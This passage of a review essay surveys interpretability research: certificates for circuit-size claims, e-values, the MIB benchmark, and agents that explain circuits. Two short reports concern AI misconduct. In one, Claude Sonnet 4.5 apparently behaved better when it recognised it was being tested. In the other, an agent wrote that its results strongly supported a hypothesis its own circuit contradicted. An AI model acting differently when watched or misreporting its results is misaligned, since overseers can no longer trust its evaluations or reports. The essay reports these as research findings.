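In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the more general problem of which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and how many interventions that takes. They define a certificate as a rule for when to assert a claim, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever asserting it if it is false. This bound holds whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. A claim therefore needs enough data to be asserted, whereas in the strict tests of Shi and colleagues, too little data leads to a pass.

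The cost depends on how hard it is to tell the true mechanism, $\theta$, from the mechanisms that would make the claim false. For a false alternative $\theta'$, He and colleagues define the information distance as

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\, \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

Here $a$ is a type of intervention, $w_a$ is the share of trials given to it, and $P^a_\theta$ gives the probabilities of its outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average evidence that one trial provides for $\theta$ over $\theta'$, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, under the best mix of interventions.

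He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to succeed on a true claim needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a distance of 0.01 requires about 300 interventions. Reducing the error rate to 1% raises this only to about 460, but halving the distance doubles it.

If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one recurrent and one a simple chain, whose output probabilities at a particular delay are identical for every input. Someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

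### What a sufficient set of heads is

To apply this to circuits, He and colleagues used interchange interventions on pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. They swapped the outputs of a set of attention heads, only at the last token. A swap succeeds if the model now prefers the other prompt's answer. A set is sufficient if its swaps succeed at a rate above a threshold, usually 90%. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

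This set is much narrower than the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which has to perform the task while everything else is ablated. The set only has to carry the information that decides the answer, because the rest of the network keeps running normally. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set contains three heads, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all S-inhibition heads in the 26-head circuit. The swap happens only at the last token, so the set could not include duplicate token heads for their work at the second "John".

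For a single set with success rate $\mu$ and threshold $\tau$, the distance is

$$\mu \log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

A set that succeeds 94% of the time, tested against a threshold of 90%, has a distance of 0.0102, so certifying it takes a minimum of about 293 interventions. He and colleagues met this case in a small recurrent network, where the median certificate took 1,280 interventions. Not knowing in advance which set is best or how often it succeeds adds to the number required. With a gap of two percentage points instead of four, the minimum rose to about 1,260 and the median to 5,810.

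Certifying that a success rate clears a threshold can take many interventions when the two are close. The three heads in GPT-2 small succeed 90.5% of the time, and certifying that they clear 90% took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In another model of the same size, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the median was 391.

### One witness or every smaller set

"Some set of at most three heads is sufficient" is an existential claim, so one example, or witness, proves it. Experimenters can search for the witness however they like, even with gradients, intuition or an unreliable automated method, as long as they count only the evidence collected after proposing the set.

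He and colleagues have to correct for trying several sets, since any of them might do well by luck. They give each candidate a weight when they propose it, starting with 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third, and so on. A candidate with a smaller weight needs stronger evidence, but the amount of testing needed grows only with the logarithm of the evidence required. The correction therefore depends on how early the search proposes the right set, not on how many sets exist, which was about $10^{26}$ in the largest search.

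Proving that no smaller set is sufficient means ruling out every smaller set, and a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs of heads. Most sets are easy to exclude. If the threshold for sufficiency is a 90% success rate, a set that met it would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures in a row are enough to exclude a set. Sets close to the threshold need hundreds of trials.

The universal claim needs no correction for the number of sets tested. If the claim is false, some smaller set is sufficient, and the experimenters can assert the claim only if they wrongly exclude that set. The chance of this is at most 5%, no matter how many other sets they test.

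### Six versions of GPT-2

He et al. calculated circuit sizes for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and for five models of the same size that Stanford researchers trained with one recipe but different random seeds. All six models chose the right name on at least 98.9% of IOI prompts. The results below come from 2,048 prompt pairs.

| Model | Best pair succeeds | Best set of up to three succeeds | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
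|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The five Stanford models, which differ only in their seed, need two or three heads at the 95% threshold and two at 90%. Comparing them with GPT-2 small is less controlled, because they also scale their attention scores differently. He and colleagues checked every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, so three heads is the exact minimum at 90% for these prompts. Four is the minimum at 95% only among the 14 heads with the largest individual effects.

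A three-head circuit in one seed model and a two-head circuit in another might therefore reflect a difference of five percentage points in how well the best pair works. Circuit size can also change this way within a single training run. Over the second half of training, the size at 95% for seed 21 went from two to three and back to two as its best pair moved between 93.7% and 96.3%, while its accuracy on the task barely changed.

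### Predicting the cost of a claim

The GPT-2 experiments used tables of results that He and colleagues had already computed. Other experiments tested claims live in seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions, though not every model did every task.

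For each combination of model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and then estimated the success rates on several thousand new prompt pairs. Before the live test, they recorded each claim, its candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of interventions. Each live trial used a freshly drawn prompt pair.

Of the 223 claims tested, 220 were certified. The other three all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the leading sets succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. For 89% of the certified claims, the amount of testing needed fell within the predicted range, which was designed to contain it 80% of the time. Every certified set later exceeded its threshold on a separate sample, although in five cases the margin was too small to be conclusive.

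He et al. registered a claim only if the set had already beaten the threshold in the pilot, so the 220 out of 223 is not a success rate for circuit claims in general. The result shows that they could confirm claims that already looked true, and could say beforehand what resources this would take. That would help a team decide whether a claim is worth testing.

The table gives some of the results for a 90% threshold.

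| Model and task | Certified size | Trials to show that a set suffices | Trials to exclude all single heads | Trials to exclude all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, capitals | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, capitals | 2 | 132 | 800 | not needed |
| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |
| SmolLM2 360M, IOI | 3 | 216 | 960 | 233,210 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, IOI | 3 or 4 | 201 | 672 | 112,688 |
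| Qwen2.5 7B, IOI | 2 to 7 | 777 | 1,568 | not tested |

Finding the exact size of the smallest sufficient set can take a thousand times as much work as showing that some small set is enough. He and colleagues found the exact size in only 6 of the 16 combinations. For IOI in the largest model, they could only narrow the smallest set to between two and seven heads. Each certificate has a 5% error rate, so an exact size that depends on three certificates could be wrong up to 15% of the time.

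### Reading the claim off a score

He et al. compared certificates with the usual practice of scoring every candidate on one batch of prompts and making the claim if the best score beats the threshold. They chose thresholds slightly above the true success rate of each GPT-2 model's best set, so every claim was false. When the threshold was half a percentage point above the true rate, the usual practice led to accepting the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

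The samples are too small to reliably detect a difference of half a percentage point. For a set that succeeds about 90% of the time, the standard error is 3 points with 100 prompts and 0.7 with 2,000. Choosing the best of many candidates adds further error, because the winner often scored high by chance on that batch. In 3,600 simulated audits of false claims, whose thresholds were half a point or two points too high, the certificates accepted none.

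A difference of half a percentage point may not matter much in itself, but it can affect circuit size, because a set that scores 90.2% meets a 90% threshold and one that scores 89.8% does not. Two teams that determine sizes from their scores could therefore report different sizes entirely because of sampling.

### Multiplying evidence from two studies

If two teams test the same claim separately, they can combine their evidence using e-values. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value as the value of a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the claim is false. An e-value can be read as the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a payout of $20 or more is at most 5%.

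When independent experiments test the same null, the product of their e-values is also an e-value, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, and $1 \times 1 = 1$. In betting terms, the second team stakes everything the first team won.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a given set of heads succeeds at most 90% of the time. Both teams bet on a rate of 95%, so each success multiplies their stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5.

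- The first team observes 96 successes and 4 failures, which gives an e-value of 11.2.
- The second team observes 58 successes and 2 failures, which gives 5.8.

Neither e-value reaches 20, but their product is about 65. If the two teams had used the same prompts, their results would not be independent, so they could not multiply the e-values. Vovk and Wang show that they could still average them, which gives 8.5. The evidence behind a certificate is also an e-value, so two independent certificates for the same claim at the 5% level have a combined e-value of at least 400.

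Multiplying the two teams' e-values gives a misleading result if the second team tests a different claim. Suppose the set really succeeds 88% of the time, and the second team's null is that the rate is at most 80%. The second team bets on 90%, so a success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and a failure by 0.5. With 352 successes and 48 failures, its e-value is about 3,600. The first team, still testing the 90% threshold, gets 88 successes and 12 failures, for an e-value of 0.028. It would be a mistake to read the product, about 102, as strong evidence that the set beats 90%, because the true rate is 88% and the only team that tested the 90% claim found evidence against it.

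The product is valid evidence only against the possibility that both nulls are true. Rejecting that possibility means that at least one of the two claims holds, in this case the weaker one. To assert both claims, a researcher needs enough evidence for each separately.

Claims that sound the same can be about different heads and measures. Asiaee certified that three heads in GPT-2 small score at least 0.9 on IOI, and so did He and colleagues. Asiaee tested name movers and measured the average share of the logit difference that returns, while He and colleagues tested S-inhibition heads and measured how often the answer switches. Both claims can be true, but multiplying the evidence would establish only that at least one of them is. Before multiplying, researchers would have to agree on the model, heads, prompts, intervention, measure and threshold, most of which a claim has to specify anyway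 to be comparable.

### Equal sizes and different algorithms

He et al. certified that the smallest set of heads sufficient for naming capitals has exactly three heads in both the 0.5-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models. This does not show that the two models run the same algorithm, because the three heads could carry the country's name in one model and the capital's name in the other, and the swap would succeed in both.

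Different sizes are not evidence of different algorithms either, although He and colleagues tend to present them that way. In all five Stanford models, the only sufficient pair at 90% combines a head in layer 8 with a head in layer 9 or 10. That would fit a single mechanism that two heads carry almost completely in some models and less completely in others. Confirming this would require testing what the heads transmit.

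Certificates could help with such a test because they require only a series of successes and failures. For IOI, researchers could use the sentences in which Wang and colleagues inverted the information about the repeated name's position but kept the name itself intact. They could then try to certify, in each model separately, that patching the chosen heads from these sentences makes the model rank the wrong name above the correct one on more than half of the prompts. If the claim held in one model and its opposite held in the other, the heads would be transmitting different information, even if the two circuits had the same certified size.

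## Pooling circuit findings, and the case against a single vocabulary

Two teams can combine their evidence only if they have tested the same claim. Interpretability researchers already share benchmarks, stored circuits and code, and in 2026 several groups trained or tested automated systems on pooled circuits. Most of this work lets researchers compare search methods but not findings, because few of the shared files record what a circuit computes.

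### What the MIB leaderboard compares

MIB, the 2025 benchmark with a private test set, makes circuits easier to compare by fixing many of the choices that would otherwise differ between them. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Competitors submit either circuits at nine size limits, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or edge scores that the organisers use to build the circuits.

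Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on this benchmark. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the logits of the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Plotting $f$ against circuit size gives a curve, from which they compute two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If $f$ is 0.6, 1 and 1.4 over three equal ranges of size, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but CMD is 0.27.

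Three teams entered the circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of four existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues filtered out edges whose effect changed sign when they resampled the prompts. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. These are some of the results for IOI in November 2025.

| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR |
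|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.72 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Edges with a stable sign | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The path method ties for the best CMD in GPT-2 small but does little better than chance in Qwen, so a ranking of methods on one model may not hold on another.

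The CMD and CPR in the same row usually cannot come from the same circuits. A curve that averages 2.43 is at least 1.43 away from 1 on average, yet the CMD for averaged scores is 0.03. The same method therefore produces two different circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, presumably because selecting edges by signed score favours those that help the right answer, while selecting by the size of the effect also keeps those that hurt it.

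The scores also depend mainly on large circuits. If faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit has half the edges and then rises evenly to 1, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which equals the random score for GPT-2 small. This suggests that the area is computed on a linear scale, where circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range. A method could fail completely on these circuits, which are small enough for people to read, and its score would worsen by only about 0.02.

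Even a perfect ranking of methods would not show how their findings compare. Two methods that both score 0.02 may have kept different edges, and neither team has to propose what any head does.

MIB's other track comes closer, because competitors must locate a named variable in the model's activations and the organisers test the proposed location by intervention. The only team that entered this track improved on earlier scores partly by using non-linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible maps can make an algorithm fit a network with random weights, so the improvement may come from the map rather than from the model.

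### Circuits stored without claims

The files that competitors upload to MIB form a small public collection of circuits. Each file lists components and edges and gives each one either an importance score or a yes/no value. It has no field for what the circuit computes.

Researchers also share attribution graphs, such as the 99 in which Kenney counted wiring patterns. Without a common way to state what each graph computes, researchers can check such patterns only against the topic of the prompt.

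### Training one network on many circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) pools circuits to train a single system that finds circuits in models it was not trained on. The method, Graph Circuit Learning, uses a graph neural network, which updates its description of each node with information from neighbouring nodes. Each node represents an edge of the transformer, and two nodes are neighbours if one edge feeds the other. For each edge, the system receives activations from the clean and altered prompts and gradients from the clean run. It returns the probability that the edge belongs to the circuit.

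The reason for using neighbours is that edges interact. If patching one edge changes the output by $\delta_1$, patching another changes it by $\delta_2$, and patching both changes it by $\delta_{12}$, the interaction is

$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

Suppose two heads can each copy the right name. Patching either head's edge to the output changes nothing, but patching both lowers the logit difference by 3, so $I = -3$. A single score for each edge doesn't record this interaction.

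Training requires correct answers, which nobody has for ordinary language models. Tan and colleagues therefore used small transformers from InterpBench. To make each one, InterpBench's creators compiled a written program with Tracr, then trained a new model to keep the same circuit but have more natural weights. Tan and colleagues trained on 25 model-task pairs and tested on 16 others.

The median AUROC on the test pairs was 0.946. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. The median was 0.926 without connections between neighbours. EAP-IG, which needs no training on other circuits, had the highest median.

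Even with an AUROC of 0.946, a system can make many mistakes when circuits are small. The median test model has 262 edges, and the median circuit contains 5.7% of a model's edges, or about 15 in a model of that size. The average circuit edge would then rank below about 13 of the 247 edges outside the circuit. When Tan and colleagues allowed the system no more edges than the true circuit had, a median of 53% of its choices were correct and it found 46% of the circuit, which was worse than both ACDC and EAP.

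The 25 training pairs also belong to only seven groups of related pairs, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated pairs would. Tan and colleagues compared the programs' text, structure and behaviour, and the circuits' edges and component roles, to decide which pairs were too similar to appear in both training and testing. They acknowledge that these checks do not fully establish whether two pairs are related, so pooling circuits raised the same problem of judging similarity as comparing them did.

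While cleaning the data, they dropped 48 of the 84 InterpBench pairs because those pairs had the same circuits as eight pairs they kept. So 56 of the 84 pairs share at most eight sets of edges. The circuits are tiny, which makes coincidences likely, but a list of edges still cannot identify the task for most of this collection.

### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 84 circuits to test whether language models can supply the missing descriptions. The researchers traced each of the 163 components back to the program and gave it a short note and one of five role tags (mapper, aggregator, combiner, router or indicator). For example, in a model that computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", an MLP block is an indicator that detects "x" and an attention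 head is an aggregator that averages the result.

Their agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component it does the following:

1. Write and run code to observe the component's activations or attention.
2. Propose a role.
3. Plan an intervention, including the result that would refute the proposal, and run it.
4. If the result refutes the proposal, try again, up to three times in all.

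Only then does it see the five tags and choose one.

| Model | Correct tags | Quality of notes (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Tagging every component "mapper" would already be right 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the notes and task descriptions, including their own. Khan and colleagues took the lower of the two grades, partly because a model may favour its own answers. Stronger models have appeared since, so the coding failures in particular may be out of date.

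A correct tag is weak evidence that the agent tested anything. Claude's tag accuracy fell only from 79% to 73% without the intervention step. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it what steps to follow. It identified as many of these tasks as their own agent did. However, it intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

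Performance on these small models also didn't predict performance on a real one. For a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini tended to treat a component as a cause just because its output correlated with the answer.

The tags can be compared across circuits, but they are too coarse to describe a mechanism, since 72 of the 163 components are tagged as mappers. The notes are more specific, but comparing two of them requires a judge. The most useful part of the agent's output is the intervention plan, which includes a prediction and code. Another team could run the same kind of test on its own circuit and see whether the prediction holds, so the plan is closer to a comparable claim than the tag or the note.

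### When the published explanation is the answer key

The obvious way to grade an agent on real models is to compare its explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found problems with the published explanations. For example, Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160m a previous token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

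The model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could also recite the IOI circuit from memory, including head numbers and roles, so an agent's confirmation of the circuit may not be independent evidence. The agent's accuracy fell when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. Still, IOI reports from two agents with the same training data should not count as separate replications.

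Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of heads without knowing the correct groups. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They separately swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and those that determine what it copies, then used the average change in predictions as the distance between the heads. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much closer heads are to their own group than to the nearest other group. In GPT-2 small, the published IOI groups scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28. The published groups scored 0.10 in Pythia-160m and only 0.02 for Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium.

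This lets another team measure whether heads do the same job, though only within one model. Distance between layers may also affect the score, since a head moved to another layer reads a different residual stream.

### Running the code behind the findings

Pooled findings are only as reliable as the experiments behind them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads an interpretability study, runs its code, repeats the experiments and tests the conclusions on new data or models. They applied it to ten repositories written by people and twenty written by a research agent, half of them replications of known results and half open-ended.

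More than 90% of the thirty items had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The first figure does not mean that nine findings in ten are false, because agents produced two-thirds of the sample, one of the checks is for redundant code, and an item counted as failed if any of three evaluation runs failed it.

Some individual failures were serious. An agent that repeated the IOI study wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference. Another reported a correlation of 0.66, but the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples, and the evaluator got 0.72 on the whole dataset. One human-written repository lacked the code for two reported experiments, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

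Three of the paper's authors checked the same outputs by hand, with one person checking each output. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 problems they identified, and 51 they had missed. But its tests of whether a finding generalises were sometimes shallow, such as checking only that early layers played a broadly similar role in a new model.

Using a shared vocabulary would not have revealed any of these errors. A rule learned from the −4.2% circuit would look as tidy as one learned from a faithful circuit, so each entry in a pool of findings needs working code attached.

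### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Some researchers doubt that the field should seek a single formal vocabulary. In the pragmatic view that Méloux, Maniu and colleagues describe, an explanation only has to support prediction and control. If so, a network can have several good explanations, and there is little point in forcing them into one form.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network's internal computation is itself an explanation of its behaviour, and that this explanation is unique. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

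The small XOR networks pose a difficulty for this position because more than one algorithm passed the causal test on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the full computation is the unique explanation and that each algorithm summarises it. This reply keeps the explanation unique but gives no reason to prefer one summary over another. Matching steps to activations also requires a translation between them, so the problem of flexible maps remains.

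The case for a common vocabulary does not depend on who is right in this argument, because even someone who cares only about control needs to know whether two accepted explanations predict the same result for a planned intervention.

### Usefulness before theory

A more practical objection is that formal comparison is a poor use of researchers' time. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

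Its leading example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations that represented this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The experiment did not require a circuit or a theory of circuits.

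The team offers its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, as a cautionary example. The researchers improved how accurately the learned features reconstructed activations, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on these features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

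A formal vocabulary could fail in the same way if its rules got better every year at telling stored circuits apart but didn't help anyone predict anything. However, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop, and one reader replied in a comment that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs based on their expected use.

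The better answer is to test the vocabulary on a proxy task. Researchers could give one group the GPT-2 and Pythia findings on IOI in prose and another group the same findings as formal rules, then ask both to predict which ablations will do the most damage in a model nobody has studied. If the rules don't improve the predictions, the pragmatists have a strong case. Aljaafari and colleagues report that their rules transfer between model families, which is encouraging but doesn't test whether the rules lead to better predictions than prose does.

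### Fixing the wrong units too early

Researchers might also standardise on the wrong units. They still disagree about whether neurons have clear meanings, and heads or learned features could prove just as poor a basis. Once hundreds of stored rules refer to heads, researchers will have a reason to keep using them to describe networks. Head 2.6 has kept a doubtful label for a long time even without a formal standard.

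Khan and colleagues say their five tags are not meant as a general classification, and they withhold the tags from the agent until it has tested its own description. A shared database could limit the damage in a similar way by storing the intervention and its result first, then adding the label later and letting others revise it.

MIB measures the size of circuits made of different units on one scale, by counting edges. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and part of a component counts as the same fraction of those edges. If a component has ten outgoing edges and the circuit keeps 192 of its 768 dimensions, the kept part counts as 10 × 192/768 = 2.5 edges. Researchers can then compare the sizes of circuits made of components, edges or single dimensions without deciding which unit is right. Nobody has a similar conversion for what the units compute, so for now a standard for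 recording tests is safer than a fixed list of parts and roles.

### Whether explanations have to unify

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a good explanation has to bring separate cases together. Hempel and Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explaining something means deducing it partly from a general law, a standard that a circuit describing only GPT-2 small would not meet. On a mechanistic account, tracing the steps from cause to effect in one system is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field using the mechanistic account, so under their definition a finding about a single model can be a complete explanation.

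In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, nevertheless count unification among the virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, and think current methods often neglect it. They do not put it among the virtues they consider most important for choosing between explanations, which are simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they measure how well $E$ ties the observations together by

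$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

They call this co-explanation. Unification is its expected value over the observations that could have occurred.

Suppose a theory implies that GPT-2 and Pythia either both have S-inhibition heads or both lack them, with equal probability. The probability of finding the heads is then 0.5 for each model and 0.5 for both together. Dividing the joint probability by the product of the separate ones measures how much the theory unifies the findings, and here it gives 0.5/0.25 = 2, or one bit (log base 2). A rival theory treats the models as unrelated and gives each finding a probability of 0.9, so the joint probability is 0.81 and the ratio is 1, or zero bits. The rival predicts the evidence better although it unifies nothing. Unification is therefore a reason to look for a common account of two circuits, but it doesn't justify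 accepting one that fits either circuit worse.

Wu and colleagues showed that the matrix and coset accounts of networks that combine permutations were both partly right and had the same gap. They found this gap even though the two teams behind the accounts had not agreed on a vocabulary beforehand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later introduced their framework with the dispute between these accounts, which they regard as mutually inconsistent, and they want criteria for choosing between them. But choosing the more virtuous one would have left the gap in place.
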